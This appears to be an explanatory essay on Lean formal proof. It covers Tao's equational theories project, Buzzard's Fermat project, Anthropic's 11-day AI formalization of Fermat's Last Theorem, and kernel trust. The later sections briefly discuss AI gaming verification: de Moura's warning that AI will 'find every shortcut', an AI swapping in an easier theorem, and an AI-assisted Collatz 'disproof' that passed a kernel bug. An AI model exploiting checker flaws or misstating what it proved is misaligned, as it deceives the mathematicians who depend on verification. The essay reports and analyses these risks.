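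Most of those proofs came from automated theorem provers such as Vampire and Prover9, conventional programs that search for a proof by applying fixed rules of logic. People wrote very few by hand. A typical prover assumes the first law and the opposite of the second, then derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. Contributors wrote scripts to translate the results into Lean, so nobody had to trust the provers. They also used Z3, the solver de Moura had built before Lean.

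Some participants had hoped that language models would write many of the proofs, but Bolan and colleagues found the conventional provers much more effective. ChatGPT did guess a set of rewriting rules that, once verified, settled every implication from one law. Language models also helped write the project's web tools and completed some lines of Lean. On most of the hard cases, they offered nothing the human participants could not already suggest. These were public models from 2024 and early 2025, well behind those available now.

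Contributors also trained a small neural network on 60% of the answers, and it predicted held-out answers with 99.7% accuracy. At that accuracy, it would get about 66,000 of the 22 million answers wrong, so it could help people decide where to look but could not settle any of the questions.

The project reached its main goal on 14 April 2025. For finite magmas, the only open question, apart from its mirror image, is whether x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x. Bolan and colleagues suspect that it does not, but nobody had found a finite counterexample by March 2026, when the follow-up study *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* appeared.

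### Did Lean replace trust?

The project supports de Moura's claim about trust better than the Liquid Tensor Experiment does. It had more than fifty contributors, and at least five of the paper's 34 authors list no institution. Earlier online collaborations, such as the Polymath projects, relied on human moderators to review and combine contributions, which could not have worked for millions of statements.

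The proofs also needed checking, because many of the informal ones contained non-trivial errors, according to Bolan and colleagues. Some contributors produced false proofs of the implication that is still open, because they had misunderstood how a prover interprets variables and had given it the wrong problem. Lean would have rejected such a proof, since the project had already fixed what each law meant.

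Lean individually checked only 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones. Ordinary programs outside Lean worked out the rest of the 22 million answers from these. A bug in those programs could produce a wrong answer without any error in Lean, but the rules they apply are simple, so the risk is small.

The organisers created tasks, reviewed all the code, helped people who were stuck and checked that the definitions were right. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the principal investigator and senior postdocs on a large experiment. Software took over some of the clerical work that Tao had done for PFR by recording who had claimed each task and preventing two people from claiming the same one. The Fermat project later adopted this system.

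The project started with too few maintainers, and some early mistakes were hard to undo. For instance, contributors developed a theory of free magmas before realizing that mathlib already had one. Tao kept a log of progress, which he updated daily at the busiest times. When the project reached its goal, Tao (2025) turned straight to the unfinished paper. He asked the people who had claimed sections about their progress and pointed out one section that nobody had claimed.

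### Did it need a crowd?

The figure of 22 million makes the collaboration look larger than it was. A single computer search settled more than 13 million of the questions. Bolan and colleagues later found that Prover9, an old program no longer in active development, can prove every true implication with suitable settings. An expert working alone might therefore have handled most of the project. Participants had to learn to use the provers as they went, and say they would do some of the work more efficiently now.

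The crowd mattered more for the hard cases. No single method could settle them all, and people who joined later brought techniques that the first participants did not know. When someone found a proof by hand, another contributor could write code to look for other implications that the same idea would settle. Some contributors also studied computer-generated proofs to find out why they worked.

Like the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the project brought together strangers, some of them new to Lean, and some of the most experienced Lean users. The authors include Mario Carneiro, Floris van Doorn and Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO.

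Tao had also chosen a problem that suited this way of working. His slides list the features he wanted, including loosely connected pieces, elementary mathematics, easily checked contributions and a precise measure of progress. Few research problems have all of these. A typical one has a few very hard steps, and a failed attempt at one may produce nothing that others can use. In Tao's project, an idea that failed on one implication might still settle a thousand easier ones.

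So the project is good evidence that strangers can do original mathematics together in Lean when the problem splits easily, but much weaker evidence about problems that don't. The paper makes a similarly limited claim, calling the project a success but describing its subject as "a comparatively simple structure" and suggesting that the method could be a model for more sophisticated ones.

Proof assistants other than Lean can also support work like this. The Busy Beaver Challenge, another online collaboration, analysed about 180 million simple computing machines to find the longest that a five-state machine can run before stopping. Its final proof is in Coq. Its participants turned to formal proof late in the project, whereas Tao's project used it from the beginning.

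The project offers mixed evidence for de Moura's claim that formal proofs help people understand mathematics. It led to some new discoveries, including a family of magmas whose finite members always seem to have n² or 2n² elements, though nobody has proved this. But Bolan and colleagues wonder whether using automated provers so early caused them to miss more interesting proofs. They developed a detailed theory of one law, and finite counterexamples later made that theory unnecessary. If they had found the counterexamples first, they would never have developed the theory.

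Later work has relied heavily on automation. In the March 2026 study of 990 laws, a computer could find a finite counterexample for every false implication. In *Case Study*, Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026) returned to Tao's original questions to study how a conventional prover can refute implications that have no finite counterexample. The prover derives everything its rules allow, and if it never reaches a contradiction, some counterexample must exist. They could refute 304 false implications only in this way, and at least 196 of those have no finite counterexample.

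### Tao on AI since then

*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, March 2026) presents AI as a continuation of the tools people have long used and argues that it should remain centred on people. By September Tao was much more worried. He and 24 other Fields medalists issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which says language models can now solve major open problems in many fields and argues that AI companies are harming mathematics by treating those problems as benchmarks.

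Tao developed the argument the following month in a lecture at Caltech, *Math 2.0* (2026). He had planned the lecture more than a year earlier as "Machine Assisted Proof", but wrote that recent events had led him to change it significantly. He said that proofs were scarce for most of history, so solving problems was a reasonable stand-in for the deeper goals of mathematics. Now that AI can produce proofs in abundance, he considers it "actively harmful" to pursue solutions for their own sake. He also called AI's abilities "extremely jagged" and said that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, even with enormous amounts of computing power.

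Tao and de Moura both value understanding over merely producing proofs. But de Moura's program manager just needs the holes filled, and the finished proof is much the same whether volunteers or AI systems fill them. Tao cares who fills them, because he wants AI to help sustain the community of mathematicians as well as the mathematics.

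## Kevin Buzzard's Fermat project and the AI that finished first

AI has already overtaken one of the projects de Moura cites. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, was nearly two years into a five-year plan to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic announced on 4 September 2026 that its Claude models had done it in 11 days.

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A reviewer's question had exposed a gap in his earlier version, and he needed a year to repair it, partly with help from his former student Richard Taylor.

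### The five-year plan

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council is funding Buzzard's project with a £1 million grant that runs from October 2024 to September 2029. Buzzard promised to reduce the theorem to results already known in the 1980s, add basic objects of modern number theory to mathlib, and create a document in which people could explore the modern proof. He did not promise a complete formal proof by the end of the grant.

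Taylor planned almost the whole route of that modern proof, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the project's own description. The proof avoids two of the deep theorems that Wiles needed and works towards a general result that other number theorists could use.

By de Moura's count, more than 50 people had contributed to the project by May 2026. Buzzard has said that about 30 people wrote code at first and that he knew all of them. The project was still unfinished that summer. The blueprint for its first phase was 86 pages long, and the project still assumed major results from the 1980s and earlier. But it had produced Lean code on deformation rings, which are central to Wiles's method, and Anthropic's agents later adapted some of that code.

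In October 2024, almost as soon as the project started, de Moura used it to make his case, asking an audience to imagine checking by hand an AI-generated proof as long and complex as that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The written proof takes more than 200 pages, and Buzzard estimated that a formal one would need over a million lines on top of mathlib. Lean's developers also present the project on their website as a demonstration of scale and a future source of AI training data.

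### How the proof works

The agents followed Wiles's older route, as Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor set it out in 1995. The argument assumes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. The equation

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

then describes an elliptic curve, known as a Frey curve. Counting the curve's points modulo each prime in turn gives a list of numbers. The curve is modular if these numbers match the coefficients of a modular form, a function of complex numbers with a great deal of symmetry. Each modular form has a level, a whole number that describes which symmetries it has. The rest of the proof goes as follows:

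1. Work by Barry Mazur shows that a certain algebraic object attached to the Frey curve cannot break into simpler pieces. The third step needs this.
2. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular. It starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which supplies a modular form that matches the curve modulo 3, and then shows that there must be an exact match. For curves where this fails, Wiles switches from 3 to 5.
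3. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then gives a modular form of level 2 that matches the curve modulo p.
4. No such form of level 2 exists, so there was no solution to begin with.

In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard noted that the AI's version of Mazur's argument covers only p ≥ 17. An earlier team had already formalized the theorem for regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so the smaller odd primes are covered too.

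### Eleven days in August

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads a group at Columbia University, wanted to see how far Claude could get. The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.

According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research lab, they succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform Peng built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Prove2Me is much like a blueprint for AI agents. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others started on it, and they caught several false ones.

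Dozens of agents worked in parallel from 7 to 17 August. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks for Mazur's part of the argument, but they finished it that evening. They wrote about 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511. The model, an internal one roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, generated about six billion tokens (fragments of words). By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which Hales led, took about 20 years of human work.

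Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote "no mathematics and no Lean" beyond one line stating the goal. Peng sometimes suggested priorities, for example "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

But the agents started with a great deal of human work. They had Wiles's proof and the 1995 account of it, and they built on mathlib. They took the opening reduction from Buzzard's blueprint and adapted 106 files from his project and the one on regular primes. The adapted files are a small share of more than 60,000, though their number may understate how useful they were.

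Buzzard's check of the result illustrates de Moura's claim about trust, because he could judge the proof without trusting Anthropic or reading 13 million lines. When Anthropic emailed him, he took the sender for a crank. He later tried to compile the code, but his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and they gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled there, though it took nearly 20 times as long as mathlib. He also ran comparator, a program from the Lean FRO that confirms that a proof establishes a given statement and uses only permitted axioms.

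### What is left for Buzzard

Buzzard congratulated Anthropic and conceded that its proof achieved some of his project's aims. It went further than he had promised to go, because it proved everything instead of assuming results known by the end of the 1980s.

He also wrote that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from it, since he had already been 99.9% sure that the proof was right. But he was excited that if AI can formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, it could start checking new research and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down. Buzzard worries about such gaps in the Langlands program, the large area of number theory to which Wiles's work belongs.

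In his own project, he is still adding number theory to mathlib and still plans to create the document that explains the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will do this, partly because it formalized a different proof.

The state of Anthropic's code supports his decision to continue. Anthropic asked Claude to compare the two projects and published its answers. According to Claude, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The major theorems are restricted versions that cover only what Fermat's Last Theorem needs. Pruning could probably remove some of the code. Hales reports that it cut an AI formalization of sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. But removing duplicates would not make the restricted theorems general.

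The code is also a harder test of de Moura's claim that formal mathematics is maintainable. When Anthropic moved it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of mathlib, 26% of the proof files changed and 19% needed individual repair. Lean could still find what had broken, as it did when Tao's team changed the exponent in PFR. But the amount of repair depends on how the proofs are written, and these agents were trying to finish a theorem rather than build a library.

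Buzzard had told Anthropic that AI formalizations are "now robust enough to be built upon", because this one has many layers that rest on each other. That is true within the project, but it is less clear that others will want to build on it.

By November, AI formalization was available to mathematicians with much smaller budgets. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how they can check their own papers with a subscription to a leading AI model. Buzzard introduced the post on his blog, writing that in 2024 he would probably not have believed it.

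### Did the AI check Wiles's proof?

The Lean code proves Fermat's Last Theorem, but that does not by itself confirm every step in the papers. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used pairs of AI agents to compare the code with the papers. In each pair, one agent matched a passage from a paper with the Lean code and listed the differences, and the other challenged its findings.

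The overall strategy was the same, but many intermediate results differed. For example, the Lean code defines a modular curve by matching numbers, as in the outline above. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor use geometric definitions, one of which requires a map to the elliptic curve from another special curve. Mathematicians know that these descriptions agree, but Asher's agents found no proof of this in the code. None of the differences they investigated was an error in the papers or in Lean.

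This does not weaken the final result. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only whole numbers, so an unusual definition inside the proof cannot change its meaning. But anyone who needs Ribet's theorem in general cannot cite Anthropic's version, and Anthropic warns against doing so.

The gap between a paper and its Lean code matters more when the paper is new. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof it accompanies. Readers therefore can't assume that Lean has checked the written proof's reasoning. Hansen also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics so as to guarantee a faithful translation. His examples are a more practical warning than this theorem, which rules out a perfect translator but shows little about how often a good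 one will fail on ordinary papers.

### AI writes, the kernel checks, people read

In de Moura's division of labour for proofs like this, AI writes the proof and the kernel checks it. AI can also draft the formal statement, but he told an audience in May 2026 that reading it and confirming "this is what I meant" remains "the human job". In his February 2026 essay, he calls this the "human contract". He rejects relying on AI to explain the statement in plain language, because the explanation might be wrong where accuracy matters most.

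Fermat's Last Theorem suits this arrangement unusually well. With the names changed, the statement is:

```
theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
    (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hz : 0 < z) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Anyone who learns that `ℕ` means the natural numbers, including 0, can check that this is what Fermat claimed. Without the conditions on the second line, the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard gave that version on Xena in November. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it, so the mistake is less dangerous than one that leaves the statement provable.

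Other statements are far harder to read. Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. In de Moura's arrangement, people are supposed to judge what a proof is worth by reading its statement, but here the proof is the main reason to believe the statement is right. An unproved conjecture lacks that support, and one proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines.

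### Four questions to ask

Buzzard recommends asking four questions before believing that Lean has confirmed an AI-written result. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does the proof use only the standard axioms? Does a second kernel accept it?

Checking the first question already reveals many problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but anyone who assumed the Lean files covered the headline results would have been mistaken.

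Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports what a website found when it applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved. In this small sample, most of the problems were in what people had written about the proofs.

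Comparator helps with the first question, but it isn't enough on its own. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* describes starting with a short Lean file that states a theorem without its proof. Comparator then checks a proposed solution against that file. A person still has to read the file, but an AI system can't swap in an easier theorem unnoticed.

### How far can people trust the kernel?

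In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unproven claim about whole numbers, exposed the kernel bug that Ramana Kumar discovered. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted the "disproof".

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check on part of one kind of definition. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit this because another part of Lean catches the mistake first, so a program had to send the definition straight to the kernel. The developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving a clear report. Nanoda's developer had already fixed a separate flaw in that checker, but the "disproof" had passed a week-old version of it. De Moura therefore advises people who rely on a second checker to keep both up to date.

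Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is less impressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares storing full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too. De Moura's postmortem contains a partial answer. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a specialized AI to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. The search showed that nanoda can stop false proofs that Lean's kernel would accept, though Paulson may still be right about everyday use, since Selsam was deliberately looking for bugs.

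These were programming mistakes. Hales offers some reassurance about Lean's logic, which is a separate matter. He cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, into a logic closely related to Lean's, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms. Mathematicians who trust set theory therefore have little reason to worry about switching to Lean's logic.

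Lean's developers have since tried to use proof to rule out programming mistakes. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checks the proof, so people still have to trust both set theory and the kernel. The compiler could also introduce an error, so Breitner used AI to translate the checker into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation follows the original checking method.

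De Moura has warned that AI systems trained by trial and error "will find every shortcut." So far the danger seems mostly hypothetical. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. When people rushed to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, they used con-leche.

Size is a more immediate problem. In the October post on verified kernels, de Moura lists Anthropic's proof among several developments that are too large for the way Lean currently uses external checkers. Anthropic did get its proof through nanoda, but with small changes to make the checker faster. De Moura wants checkers that can recheck just the parts that have changed.

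### A map of 29,511 theorems

Even a proof that every checker accepts may not help people understand the mathematics. De Moura argues that people will need better tools for reading proofs when AI produces formalizations of 200,000 lines or more. Emilio Jesús Gallego Arias of the Lean FRO has built one such tool, Verso Blueprint, and moved Buzzard's project onto it. Verso Blueprint, a successor to the blueprints that earlier projects used, puts the readable mathematics and the Lean code in one document and checks the code.

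Anthropic's proof is 65 times that size. Prove2Me helped the agents finish it by giving them a graph of the whole argument and a plain-language description of each theorem. But Anthropic removed the agents' comments from the published code because the comments mixed mathematics with notes on managing the work, and many of the lemmas have machine-generated names. Buzzard found it easier to explore the proof through web pages that Anthropic supplied than through the code. Readers can use those pages and Anthropic's written guide to trace which theorems lead to the conclusion, but somebody still has to explain why the argument works.
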